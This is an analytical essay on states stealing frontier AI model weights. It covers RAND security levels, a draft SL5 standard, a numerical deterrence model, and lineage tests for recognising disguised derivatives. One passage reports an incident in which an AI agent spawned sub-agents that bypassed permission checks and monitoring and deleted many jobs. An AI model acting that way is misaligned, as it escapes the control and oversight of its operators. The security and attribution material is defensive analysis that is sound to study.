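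Stolen weights are useful only for a short time, which makes theft less attractive but secrecy easier, because the state only has to keep the secret while the model gives it a lead. If a spy service uses a stolen model to break into a few hundred networks and then deletes it, a defector who brings out a copy two years later can still embarrass the government and perhaps bring sanctions on it. By then the service has read the files it wanted, and the officials who approved the theft may have moved on to other jobs.

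## The case for preventing theft first

Those who favour preventing theft first argue that a spy service could get most of what it wants from a stolen model before anyone can trace it. They want developers and governments to spend first on security that keeps the file from being copied, and to treat tracing as a fallback. In Snyder's terms, this is deterrence by denial.

### What prevention can do without

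Developers cannot recall model weights once someone has copied them. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) said that the weights of one leading model, and arguably a second, had already leaked permanently: Meta's first Llama model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both leaks began with people who had permission to hold a copy, so neither was a theft by a foreign state. Thiergart's conference talk *Security* (2025) described the harm as a loss of control over who uses the model and why.

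Prevention also doesn't depend on the steps that tracing requires, from the stolen model surfacing to a government deciding to act. Good security protects a model equally well whether a state would sell it or use it only to break into foreign networks. It works as well against North Korea as against a state that fears exposure. Even when it doesn't deter an intelligence service from trying, it keeps the service from getting the model.

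Denial is a weaker deterrent for computer files than for territory, though. An army loses soldiers and tanks when an invasion fails, but a hacking team that fails usually loses only some time and perhaps the use of a few secret software flaws, and it can try again next month. Denial therefore discourages a state only if each attempt takes a lot of resources or success looks unlikely. It helps that stolen weights soon become outdated, because a state that wants to stay at the frontier has to carry out a new theft every few months.

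Denial also depends on what the state believes about the defences, and developers have good reasons to hide the details. A foreign service can easily see some measures, such as a windowless building with guards, but discovers others only during an attack. But security that officials underrate still stops the theft and wastes the money they spent on it, whereas a lineage test they underrate has no effect on their decision, and the theft goes ahead.

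### Where the five levels come from

No defence stops every attacker, so a developer has to decide which ones it is trying to stop. Most people in the field now use the scale from RAND's 2024 report. The report identified 38 general ways of getting at a model's weights, from network intrusion to bribing staff, and sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources. It then described five security levels, each of which should stop the matching class of attacker.

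| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by those states |

The scale rests on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It listed a method of attack if it found evidence of successful use, if most of the experts who commented thought the method was likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret. The experts then scored how feasible each method would be for each class of attacker, and RAND took a rough average, though most experts commented on only a minority of the methods. A level 3 rating therefore means that informed people expect a laboratory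 to hold out against criminal gangs, not that anyone has tested it against every attack.

RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, while an engineer can memorize a description of the model's design. Most people who use a model also never need to read the weights, so the developer can keep them behind an interface that returns only answers.

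Limiting how fast data can leave the building is an especially useful defence because model weights are such large files. Suppose a model takes up two terabytes, and the only connection out of the building carries 100 kilobytes a second. That is enough for more than 15,000 words of text every second, but copying the whole model would take about 231 days. A thief who compressed the file to a quarter of its size would still need to use the connection's full capacity for about two months without anyone noticing.

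### A design for level 5

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that Thiergart co-leads, finished the first draft of a standard for the top level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drew on about 100 engineers and security specialists from AI laboratories, government and data-centre companies. They assume an attack comparable to 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for several years on a budget of up to $1 billion. They mainly have in mind a laboratory that is close to automating its own AI research. At that stage, they argue, a model is worth more for the research it does inside the company than for what customers pay to use it. A thief would presumably value it for the same reason and would not need to show it to anyone.

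The developer would train and run its most capable models on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights would be kept in even more isolated parts of this network, called weight enclaves, each inside a single facility. Only software that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed could run in an enclave, so engineers could not write and run code there on the spot. Researchers and AI models working on research would run their experiments elsewhere on the isolated network.

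A physical limit on how much data the connection out of each enclave can carry should prevent theft of the weights even if every other measure fails. The developer would have to use encrypted drives to move anything too large for the connection. That could make it impractical to train one model across several sites, because the sites need to exchange large amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some kinds of training might work with one delivery of drives a day.

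Confidential computing protects the weights while a chip is using them. The data stays encrypted until it is inside the chip, and the chip encrypts it again before sending it out. An attacker who controls the host computer or taps the cable between two chips gets only encrypted data. Current hardware falls short of this. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host computer's processor for part of their protection, and commercial designs aren't built to withstand physical tampering with the chip. Thiergart and colleagues warn that new security features take years to develop, so AI developers need to approach chip makers while the next designs can still be changed.

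The staff rules are designed on the assumption that a foreign intelligence service will try to recruit or plant an insider. Employees would fall into five tiers, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring in the higher ones. Only people in the top tier could enter the secure area without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be present at all times. Two people would have to approve any operation on the weights. The secure rooms would have radio shielding, double-door entrances and, where safety codes allow, no windows.

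The draft leaves several large problems open. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether any long-distance link between sites can withstand an attack by a state. They also want developers to screen all incoming data for hidden attacks on their models, but concede that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. Although they count a misaligned AI model as a possible insider, this version contains no measures specifically for one.

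### Where the laboratories stand

In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing level 2 and working towards level 3, that a few might have begun on level 4, and that some were much further behind. The reviews that the Financial Times reported in December 2026 still put OpenAI and Anthropic no higher than level 3. An informal guess and a later review aren't directly comparable, but together they give little sign of rapid progress over 18 months in which models became far better at hacking. Faisal reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that this level of security was "well below" what it takes to resist a state like China.

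Anthropic's complaint that RAND had no access to its internal systems is reasonable, since an outsider could miss secret controls, but an outsider could also miss weaknesses. Anthropic agrees that it can't reliably stop a capable state. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's report, summarises its appendix on protecting weights. Anthropic designed its protections to stop criminal groups, activist hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or the most skilled state attackers. It added that no frontier developer currently meets the higher standard of defending against them.

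The appendix lists ten controls, including caps on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to the weights, a list of the only programs allowed to run, and hourly checks on the identity of anyone using a privileged cloud account. Anthropic had introduced data caps and two-person approval by May 2025, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The controls apply recognisably the same ideas as the level 5 design to computers that remain connected to the outside world. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls but removed the caveats from the public version, without saying which six controls they applied to. This keeps useful information from attackers but makes the controls hard for outsiders to judge.

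Anthropic expects theft to become harder to prevent because it keeps adding computing power from different providers, some with less mature security than others, and because AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defences are maturing. It also expects its other protections to make theft more attractive. As developers check customers more carefully and make distillation harder, a state that can no longer get what it wants through an ordinary account has more reason to steal the model weights.

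The report also describes a monitoring failure at Anthropic. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and no monitoring covered any of them. The company found out only because one of them deleted a large number of jobs. It believes this was an accident and has since added controls that would very likely have prevented it. A thief who copied a file on a cluster with the same monitoring gap would not have left such an obvious sign.

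In September 2026, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI with Claude's help. The work was part of a bug-hunting programme, according to *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026). Companies run such programmes to find holes before an enemy does, and getting into some of a company's systems falls far short of copying its weights. But an intelligence service has far more people than Hacktron and would not report what it found.

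The companies have also been working on personnel and office security. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with tents and turnstiles, according to Constantin. Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its own employees. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit.

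### Who pays for slower research

Rosen proposes isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and letting fewer employees see sensitive information. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, notes that all of these could slow the development of models. Thiergart wants level 5 security but thinks the usual government methods would be too disruptive. Secret programmes divide information so strictly that an AI company using the same rules would lose too much productivity. American security clearances take too long, and many of the technical staff are not US citizens. Few leading engineers would move to a remote data centre in the desert.

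A company that accepts these costs alone falls behind its rivals, while a theft would do much of its harm to other people, such as the owners of the networks a thief attacks. Companies will therefore tend to spend less on security than the public would want. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Thiergart prefers to reward companies that reach a given level of security, for example with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules. Rosen also wants the government to share classified threat assessments and lend its own experts.

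Serving customers creates a different problem. RAND assumed that a commercial model has to be available online, and a model on a fully isolated network can't serve the public. In 2025 Thiergart listed as an open question whether a company could keep running a model for users at all under level 5. The draft standard covers only development, training and internal use, so it would protect a model best before release, when Banerjee thinks stealing one is most worthwhile. After release the developer would have to put copies in more exposed data centres. A thief could steal one of those instead, but would get the model months later, when rival and free models had partly caught up.

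### Whether level 5 would come in time

The SL5 Task Force wants laboratories to be able to reach the top security level by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. That requires developers to plan buildings, chips and vetting programmes years ahead. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028, and a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI may be one or two years from building its own successor. If those forecasts are right, the models most worth stealing could exist before laboratories can keep them secure. Thiergart said in her 2025 talk that the effort was already about three years late.

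Supporters of prevention treat this as a reason to start at once. That makes sense for later models but does little for the ones laboratories use today. For current models, developers can add more of the ordinary controls and move part of the way towards level 4. Until laboratories reach that level, "prevention first" is more a spending priority than a description of how the weights are now protected from a capable state.

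### What locking up the weights leaves out

A state can also steal the knowledge of how to build a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, examines how to protect the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A state that stole several years' worth of these improvements could train a comparable model with far fewer chips.

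Such knowledge is much harder to protect than a large file. A cap on outgoing data that delays a two-terabyte file for months would let a page of equations through immediately. The knowledge is also spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and an employee can reveal it in a conversation or a conference talk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways it can leak, and the experts they consulted rated those involving people as highly feasible even for the least capable attackers. Thiergart cites a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents on chip design.

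Discoveries made by AI models raise the same difficulty. According to Faisal, the NSA warned on 2 December 2026 that recent undisclosed findings by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. A foreign intelligence service might prefer a written description of such a finding to the model that produced it, and the description would be far smaller.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalisation as the main defence, giving each person and system only the information they need. They expect it to disrupt daily work more than weight security does, because it restricts what colleagues can tell each other. At the two highest security levels, it could mean limits on researchers' travel, and companies might need government help. A developer that thinks its weights are a likelier target than its know-how could reasonably aim for level 4 for the weights and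 only level 2 for the know-how.

Guarding the weights doesn't stop a state from stealing the know-how to train a model. This is a serious gap in the case for prevention, but guarding the weights is still useful. A thief with the weights can use the model almost immediately, while one with only the know-how still has to find the chips and data and train a model successfully. Know-how is therefore a poor substitute for a state with few chips and no strong laboratory, but a much better one for China. Lineage tests can't detect the theft of know-how either.

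### Can anything stop a determined state?

Thiergart and colleagues say only that level 5 "could plausibly thwart" the most capable attackers. Scepticism is reasonable because a state needs only one open route to the weights, and it can combine hacking with bribery, blackmail, tampered hardware and burglary. No AI company has yet run a laboratory at level 5, so there is no record of how well it would hold up.

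AI is also making some of this work easier, as AISI's Zero Energy test showed. But the models in that test started on a machine that could reach the network, whereas a weight enclave would have no route in from outside. The result is therefore better evidence about the connected systems laboratories use today than about the level 5 design. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, but they must then repair every important one, and an attacker may need only a few that they missed.

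Even so, imperfect security can prevent a lot of theft. At level 3, the intelligence services of several countries might succeed with a routine operation. At level 4, a state would have to make the theft one of its highest priorities and divert people and secret software flaws from other work. Thiergart claims, more modestly, that defenders can make attacks "a lot more expensive". That should deter a state with a mild interest in the model, though perhaps not one that sees the model as decisive for its security.

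Stronger defences might also help investigators. If only two or three governments could have broken in, a developer that discovers a theft has a short list of suspects. A similarly short list makes nuclear attribution easier. A large operation with bribed employees and agents on the ground also involves more people who could later talk. Both advantages depend on somebody noticing the theft, so a laboratory needs good monitoring as well as strong defences.

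## A state's costs and benefits, worked through with numbers

Supporters of tracing, people who expect secret use, and advocates of prevention broadly agree that a government deciding whether to steal a model would weigh what it could gain against the cost of trying and the risk of punishment. They disagree about the size of each, and a short calculation shows which disagreements matter most.

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) note in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* that writers on cyber deterrence often multiply the penalty by the chance of blaming the right attacker. For stolen weights, the calculation must also include the chances that the model surfaces and that a test recognises it.

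### The two payoffs

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that the theft succeeds | 0.5 |
| C | Cost of the attempt | 1 |
| V | Value of using the model in secret | 10 |
| W | Extra value of using it openly | 5 |
| s | Chance that secret use surfaces | 0.1 |
| d | Chance that the test recognises a derivative that has surfaced | 0.9 |
| a | Chance that others accept the finding and attribute the theft to the right state | 0.7 |
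| r | Chance that a government then responds | 0.5 |
| L | Loss that the response inflicts on the thief | 20 |

These example values are invented because nobody has measured any of the nine quantities. The unit is the cost of one attempt, so an L of 20 means the response harms the thief by twenty times that cost.

The state pays C whether or not it gets the file. If it does, it can keep the model secret or use it openly:

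- Secret use pays q(V − s·d·a·r·L) − C.
- Open use pays q(V + W − d·a·r·L) − C.

Open use always surfaces, so its formula has no s. The chance of punishment is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.315, and the expected loss is 0.315 × 20 = 6.3. A thief who uses the model openly therefore gets 15 − 6.3 = 8.7. Halving that for the even chance of failure and subtracting the cost of 1 leaves 3.35.

Secret use is discovered only one time in ten, which lowers the expected loss to 0.63. The model is then worth 9.37 to the thief, and the payoff is about 3.69.

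Without the test, open use would be worth 6.5 to the state and secret use 4. The test therefore reduces what the state could hope to gain by over two-fifths and makes secrecy the better plan, but the state still steals. This estimate probably overstates the test's effect, because an informant might expose the theft without the test.

### What a better test would change

A perfect lineage test would lower the payoff of secret use only from 3.69 to 3.65. Even if attribution and a response were also certain, the payoff would still be 3, because nine in ten secret models would never surface.

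The test has more influence on the choice between open and secret use. Open use is better only if W exceeds (1 − s)·d·a·r·L, the additional punishment the thief risks by using the model openly. In the example, that is 5.67, slightly more than the 5 that open use would add. Neither q nor C appears in this condition, so better security does not affect whether a successful thief uses the model openly or secretly.

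The gap between 5 and 5.67 is small. If the test recognised fewer than about 79% of derivatives, or if open use added 6 instead of 5, the thief would do better by using the model openly. Raising d from 0.6 to 0.9 would cut the thief's best payoff from 4.4 to 3.69, a much bigger effect than raising it from 0.9 to 1.

| Change to the example | Open use | Secret use | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
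| None | 3.35 | 3.69 | Steal and hide it |
| No test (d = 0) | 6.50 | 4.00 | Steal and use it openly |
| Perfect test (d = 1) | 3.00 | 3.65 | Steal and hide it |
| Secret use surfaces half the time (s = 0.5) | 3.35 | 2.43 | Steal and use it openly |
| Heavier response (L = 50) | −1.38 | 3.21 | Steal and hide it |
| Secret use worth little (V = 2) | −0.65 | −0.32 | Don't steal |
| Stronger security (q = 0.1) | −0.13 | −0.06 | Don't steal |

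Exposing more secret models has little effect unless the penalty is also heavier. Once s passes about 0.21, the thief does better using the model openly than hiding it, and gains 3.35. Raising s further doesn't reduce that gain.

### What it would take to stop the theft

Secret theft stops being worthwhile when the expected penalty, s·d·a·r·L, reaches V − C/q. In the example, V is 10 and C/q is 2, so the expected penalty has to reach 8. With a 3.15% chance that a successful thief is punished, L would have to be about 254, or 25 times the value of using the model in secret. A loss of about 41 would stop open use, so a threatened loss between 41 and 254 would prevent open use but leave secret theft worthwhile. If secret use surfaced half the time, a loss of about 51 would stop both.

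Hendrycks and colleagues describe measures that might do damage on the larger scale. Insiders could tamper with a rival's training data or weights, hackers could covertly sabotage a training run, and in dire circumstances a state could threaten targets unrelated to AI. These measures are meant for a state trying to stop a rival from monopolising advanced AI, which is a much stronger motive than punishing a theft. A government would probably hesitate to use them over copied weights, so r tends to fall as L rises. If r fell from 0.5 to 0.05, L would have to be about 2,540.

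The product r·L is therefore more informative than either number alone. It is 10 in the example and would have to be about 127 to stop secret theft. Baliga and colleagues find that a defender always gains from adding a retaliatory weapon more destructive than any it already has, but that adding a milder one can weaken deterrence. Presumably an attacker then expects the defender to use the milder weapon.

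Better security can lower q, raise C, or both. With the other values unchanged, neither kind of theft is worthwhile once q falls below about 0.107. Raising C to about 4.7 while q stays at 0.5 would also be enough, as would halving q and raising C to 2.4. Without a lineage test, the thief could use the model openly at no risk, and q would have to fall below 0.067. Tracing therefore makes the defenders' target somewhat easier to reach.

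Even the easier target would be hard to reach. Faisal reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are no higher than level 3, so q may now be well above 0.5 for a state like China. The result at q = 0.1 is also fragile, because secret theft would be worthwhile again if V were 11 instead of 10.

A determined state could also spend more on the attempt. If spending 3 instead of 1 raised the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.4, secret theft would be worth about 0.75 to the state. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) includes this kind of response. The defender first decides how much to spend on finding and repairing weaknesses in an AI system, and the attacker then decides how hard to search for one. The model concerns attacks on deployed systems, such as malicious prompts, but the order of moves also suits weight theft.

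Majumdar and Chavan work out the least a defender can spend to deter the attacker. They also find conditions under which the defender does best to fund only one of the two activities, or neither. A company might similarly find that the security needed to deter a state costs more than the company would lose from the theft.

### Which results survive other numbers

Some of these results depend very little on the invented values. Improving a test from recognising 90% of derivatives to recognising all of them raises the expected penalty by at most a ninth, whatever the other numbers are. If q is below C/(V + W), theft isn't worthwhile even without tests or penalties. Deterring secret use also takes a heavier penalty than deterring open use unless s is high, which in the example means above about 0.62.

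The conclusion that the state would move into secrecy is much less robust, because it depends on how W compares with the added risk of punishment. A state that expects to earn a lot by selling access may accept that risk and sell openly.

Tracing can also prevent theft if secret use is worth little to the state. With V at 2 and W at 5, a state would gain 2.5 by stealing the model if there were no lineage test, but with the test, both ways of using the model would leave it worse off. These values fit a state that wants to export AI services, provided that free models are good enough for its secret uses. People who disagree about whether tracing deters theft may have different kinds of states in mind.

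Four quantities account for most of the remaining dispute:

- d, or how well a test recognises a model that the thief has tried to disguise;
- s, or how often secret use comes to light;
- r·L, or how much punishment a state should expect after a proven finding;
- q, or how often a capable state would succeed in stealing the file.

The case for tracing depends on d and r·L being high and, against a secretive thief, on s being high too. Sceptics think s is low while the model is most useful. Advocates of prevention think it is easier to lower q than to raise d, r·L and s far enough.

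### More than one suspect

The formula treats a as fixed, but in the model of Baliga and colleagues, the chance of blaming the right attacker depends partly on what other states are doing. One defender faces several potential attackers and gets only an unreliable signal of whether an attack happened and who did it. The defender gains by retaliating against the culprit but loses by hitting an innocent state. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others can attack at lower risk.

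Suppose China began to steal models more often. Investigators who found a derivative of unclear origin would suspect China first, and Russia would run less risk. If *a* fell from 0.7 to 0.35 for Russia, open use, perhaps through a front company, would be worth 4.93 to Russia and secret use 3.84, so Russia would no longer need to hide the model. Baliga and colleagues give a real example of a state hiding behind a more likely suspect. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics.

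In their model, better detection can even weaken deterrence if the defender detects more attacks whose perpetrators are hard to identify, or if it insists on too much certainty about who was responsible. Lineage tests could have the first problem, since a match doesn't identify the thief. The risk is smaller when the seller is plainly a state-owned company.

Baliga and colleagues also conclude that a government should direct additional threats at the states whose behaviour they will change most, which may not include its most aggressive adversary. A state is easier to deter if its attacks are easy to attribute or it is especially sensitive to retaliation.

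### Failed and repeated attempts

Being able to try again doesn't by itself make a losing theft profitable. At q = 0.1, a hacking team would need ten attempts on average, at a total cost of 10, to get a model worth 9.37 after the expected penalty. If every attempt after the first cost half as much, because the team could reuse its tools and already knew the network, the average total would be 5.5 and the state would gain 3.87. Banerjee warns that a thief might get only one chance, but wouldn't be surprised if it got many.

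A government might gain nothing by punishing one isolated theft, but if it expects more, it has a reason to punish the first to deter the rest, which would raise r.

The formula also assumes that the state loses nothing beyond C when an attempt fails. If a developer catches the intruder, the state could lose agents or face sanctions. Such penalties matter more as security improves, because more attempts fail. To stop secret theft, they would have to average about 7.4 per failure at q = 0.5, but only 1.1 at q = 0.2.

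### Fear of falling behind

The formula gives a state that doesn't steal a payoff of zero, which assumes that its position would stay the same. A government that fears a rival expects its position to get worse. If it expects to lose 10 when a rival pulls far ahead, and believes that the stolen weights would prevent this, avoiding that loss is an extra reason to steal. At q = 0.1, secret theft would then leave it about 0.94 better off than doing nothing, and security would have to reduce q to about 0.05 to deter it. The same reasoning applies if the government fears that the rival will steal the model first.

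*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example in which fear leads a state to build superintelligent AI. The example assumes that states are rational and care most about survival. The United States believes that if it builds the AI, it has a 10% chance of losing control of it, and that if it doesn't, China has a 20% chance of building one. It regards losing control and falling under China's power as equally bad, so it builds the AI.

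Even so, Katzke and Futerman think both countries would prefer mutual restraint. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each does best to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. Reassurance might therefore reduce the wish to steal, which neither lineage tests nor better security can do. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a leading state that tries to signal that it won't use a decisive advantage against its rival's sovereignty. The danger in that model is a preventive attack, but a rival that believed the signal would also have less reason to steal.

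Katzke and Futerman also argue that good security against theft could make war more likely. If rivals can't keep pace with an American superintelligence project by stealing from it, they may use military force to stop it. This argument depends on AI giving its first owner a decisive military advantage, so it hardly applies to today's models.

The victim may respond to a theft by speeding up its own work. In *AI 2027*, a speculative scenario that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites, the weights of a model called Agent-2 leak to a foreign power, and the leak sets off a rush to copy and scale up the system. A scenario isn't evidence that this would happen, but a state that provokes a faster race may gain less from the theft than it expected.

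A state also has other ways to catch up. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that the Chinese companies they accuse of distilling American models develop frontier models significantly faster and at lower cost. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that operations less ambitious than stealing weights might remove much of a leader's advantage. V should therefore include only what the weights add beyond these easier methods. For a state that can already distil good models, V may be closer to 2 than to 10.

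### Who is deciding, and how well

If an intelligence agency counts only a tenth of the loss as its own, because exporters bear the rest, L would again have to be about 2,540 to deter it. A company with foreign customers could have the opposite priorities, because it would want the gains from open use and sanctions would hit it directly. The NSA, CISA and FBI write that the Chinese companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying the government ordered them to act.

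A state's attitude to risk also matters. The formula treats a 3% chance of losing 20 as equal to a certain loss of about 0.6. A cautious leader might fear that risk much more than the formula implies, while one who thinks the country is losing the race might gamble. In the example, a state that succeeds in stealing the model has a 31.5% chance of being punished if it uses the model openly and about a 3% chance if it uses it secretly. If officials ignored risks below the threshold of about 30% that Tyler mentions, tracing might make them hide the model without making them any less willing to steal it.

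Officials also have to guess at the numbers, and the defender has a reason to exaggerate its strength. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) models a defender that advertises its power to retaliate but can't reliably tell who attacked it. The paper finds that these signals sometimes deter an attacker that can't verify them. A government might therefore deter a thief by claiming a larger r·L than it could deliver.

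Finally, a state may choose badly. *Beyond Best Response* (2026), a paper on deceiving computer attackers, uses a number, λ, for how reliably an attacker picks its best option. The attacker chooses almost at random when λ is very low and almost always correctly when it is very high. In one simulated network, the defender's score stayed between about −47 and −51 as λ varied.

Poor judgement matters more when deterrence holds by only a narrow margin. In a common version of this approach, the odds of choosing one option over another grow exponentially with λ times the difference in their payoffs. At q = 0.1, where open and secret theft lose 0.13 and 0.06, a state with a λ of 50 would still steal about 4% of the time. A state with a λ of 2 would steal about 62% of the time, because losses that small would barely affect its choice. Cutting q to 0.02 would lower that state's rate to 28%.

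## How well a lineage test recognises a disguised derivative

The worked example assumed that a lineage test recognises nine in ten of the derivatives that surface. The better published tests do about that well on small models that anyone can download and nobody had tried to disguise. The largest of these have about 14 billion weights, while the biggest open models have around a trillion. There is much less evidence about deliberate disguise, and most of it comes from small experiments on one or two models.

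Accuracy also depends on whether the examiner has the suspect's weights, can only question it, or has nothing but some of its text.

### Comparing the weights

The test in *SELF*, from December 2025, fingerprints a model using the weights that determine which earlier words bear on the current one. Each layer has two tables of these weights, the query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K. For each of the first eight layers, the examiner calculates the 256 largest singular values of W_Q·W_Kᵀ, which measure how strongly a table of numbers stretches space in different directions, and the 256 largest eigenvalues of W_Qᵀ·W_K, a related measure. The resulting 4,096 numbers are rescaled to form the model's fingerprint.

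To compare two models, the examiner subtracts one fingerprint from the other, number by number, and adds up the sizes of the differences. A total below 24 counts as a match. Someone can rearrange a model's weights so that almost every weight changes but the model behaves as before. The main known rearrangements do not change this fingerprint. The researchers prove this mathematically and also check it by experiment.

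On a benchmark of 65 models from seven lineages, the test recognised 97.9% of derivatives while wrongly flagging 1% of unrelated models. The researchers chose a cut-off of 24 partly because it gave the best accuracy on that same benchmark, but any cut-off from 22 to 26 worked almost as well. The choice of layers matters more, because when they used the last eight, some unrelated models looked closer to the source than its real descendants did. A frontier model with a different design might carry its most distinctive traits in other layers.

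### Asking the suspect questions

An examiner cannot compare the weights of a model that is available only through a website, but can still ask it questions. *STEMMA* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) presents a test based on the mistakes that a derivative inherits from the original model.

The examiner gives the source model 3,000 multiple-choice exam questions, each in four versions with the options in a different order. The examiner discards questions the model gets right, because other good models get them right too. It keeps those where the model prefers the same wrong option in most versions, then drops any where an unrelated model tends to make the same mistake. The 40 best remaining questions form the fingerprint. The suspect model answers all four versions of each, and its score is the share of the 160 answers that repeat the source model's mistakes.

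In one example, a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B agreed with the original on 39 of 40 selected questions. Qwen3-1.7B, which the researchers treat as unrelated, agreed with the original on 10, about as many as guessing among four options would give.

Stemma has no fixed threshold, so Zhang and colleagues used the lowest one that flagged no more than 1% of unrelated pairs. Their benchmark of 56 models contained 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones, and the test recognised 87.8% of the related pairs. The questions had to be chosen carefully, since the test recognised only 14.3% of related pairs when it used 40 random ones.

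Four older query-based tests recognised at most 19.4% of the related pairs at the same false positive rate. One test's recognition rate rose to 81.6% when the researchers put every question to every model in the same plain format. An investigator can't arrange that with a foreign company's app, which may wrap each question in hidden instructions. Stemma still recognised 93.5% of related pairs when the researchers varied the instructions and settings around seven models without changing their weights.

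To build the fingerprint, the examiner needs the source model's internal scores for each option. Zhang and colleagues warn against using a Stemma score as the only basis for an accusation or a penalty.

### Working from text alone

An investigator may have only text that the suspect model wrote, such as a network's social media posts. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, look in such text for traces of the order of the source model's training data. Language models retain recent training examples more strongly than earlier ones, much as a palimpsest, a reused parchment, still faintly shows its older writing.

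Developers normally shuffle their training data at random, so the order can identify a training run without anyone adding a marker. Text from a person or an independent model should not favour phrases that happened to come late in that run. If the suspect text does favour them, it probably came from the model trained in that run or from a descendant.

In the simpler version, the examiner counts how many eight-token sequences the text shares with each batch of training data, then checks whether the counts rise towards the end of the run. The result is a p-value, the probability of a pattern at least this strong if the text had nothing to do with the training run. The examiner sets the false positive rate by choosing a cut-off. Flagging only texts with p-values below 0.01 would wrongly flag about one unrelated text in a hundred.

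This version of the test needs a very large amount of text. With an unaltered Pythia model of 6.9 billion parameters, 640,000 tokens gave a typical p-value of 0.30, which is no evidence of lineage. The typical p-value fell to 0.025 with 1.28 million tokens and to 0.00026 with 19.2 million tokens (roughly 14 million words). After the model had trained for another 43% of the original run, the p-value with 19.2 million tokens was back up to 0.29.

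A second version needs much less text but more work from the developer, who must repeat the last part of the training several times with the data in new orders. The examiner then checks whether the real model assigns the suspect text a higher probability than these retrained copies do. With a 7-billion-parameter model and two copies, 640 tokens gave a typical p-value of 0.0014, but a quarter of the trials gave p-values above 0.06. The model that wrote the text was again unaltered.

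On toy models, the text-only version of the test stopped working once the thief had fine-tuned on about 1% as many documents as the original training used. Removing a model's refusals takes far fewer documents, so a lightly altered copy might still be recognisable from its text. Kuditipudi and colleagues ran this test on too few models to give an overall detection rate.

The same idea yields far stronger evidence when the examiner can query the suspect model and measure the probability it assigns to the training examples. Kuditipudi and colleagues got p-values of 0.00000001 or less for all but six of the more than 40 fine-tuned models they tested. They also found strong evidence that the makers of pythia-2.8b-deduped, a popular research model, had trained it on a different version of the data from the one in its documentation. This finding is more convincing than another benchmark score because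 nobody had set up the discrepancy as a test.

| | *SELF* | Zhang and colleagues (Stemma) | Kuditipudi and colleagues (text only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed from the suspect | Weights | Answers to 40 questions in four versions | 640 to millions of tokens of text |
| Needed from the developer | Weights | Scores for each answer option | Training order, and retraining for short texts |
| What counts as a match | Distance below 24 | Score above a benchmark cut-off | Low p-value |
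| Models | 65, up to 14 billion parameters | 56, up to 14 billion | A few, up to 7 billion |
| Detection rate | 97.9% | 87.8% | No overall rate |
| False positive rate | 1% | 1% | Chosen by the examiner |

### Unrelated models that look alike

False positives matter as much as missed thefts, because a government that wrongly accuses another state will find it harder to be taken seriously next time. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares six tests that need access to a model's internals. It uses 56 models from the same seven families as the Stemma benchmark and counts any similarity of 0.5 or more as a match. Two tests flagged all or nearly all of the 672 unrelated pairs. ATTNDIFF, which compares shifts in attention, flagged 71% of them. TrFP, a new test by Tang and colleagues, measures how much each layer changes the model's internal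 representation of a prompt. It produced no false positives or false negatives.

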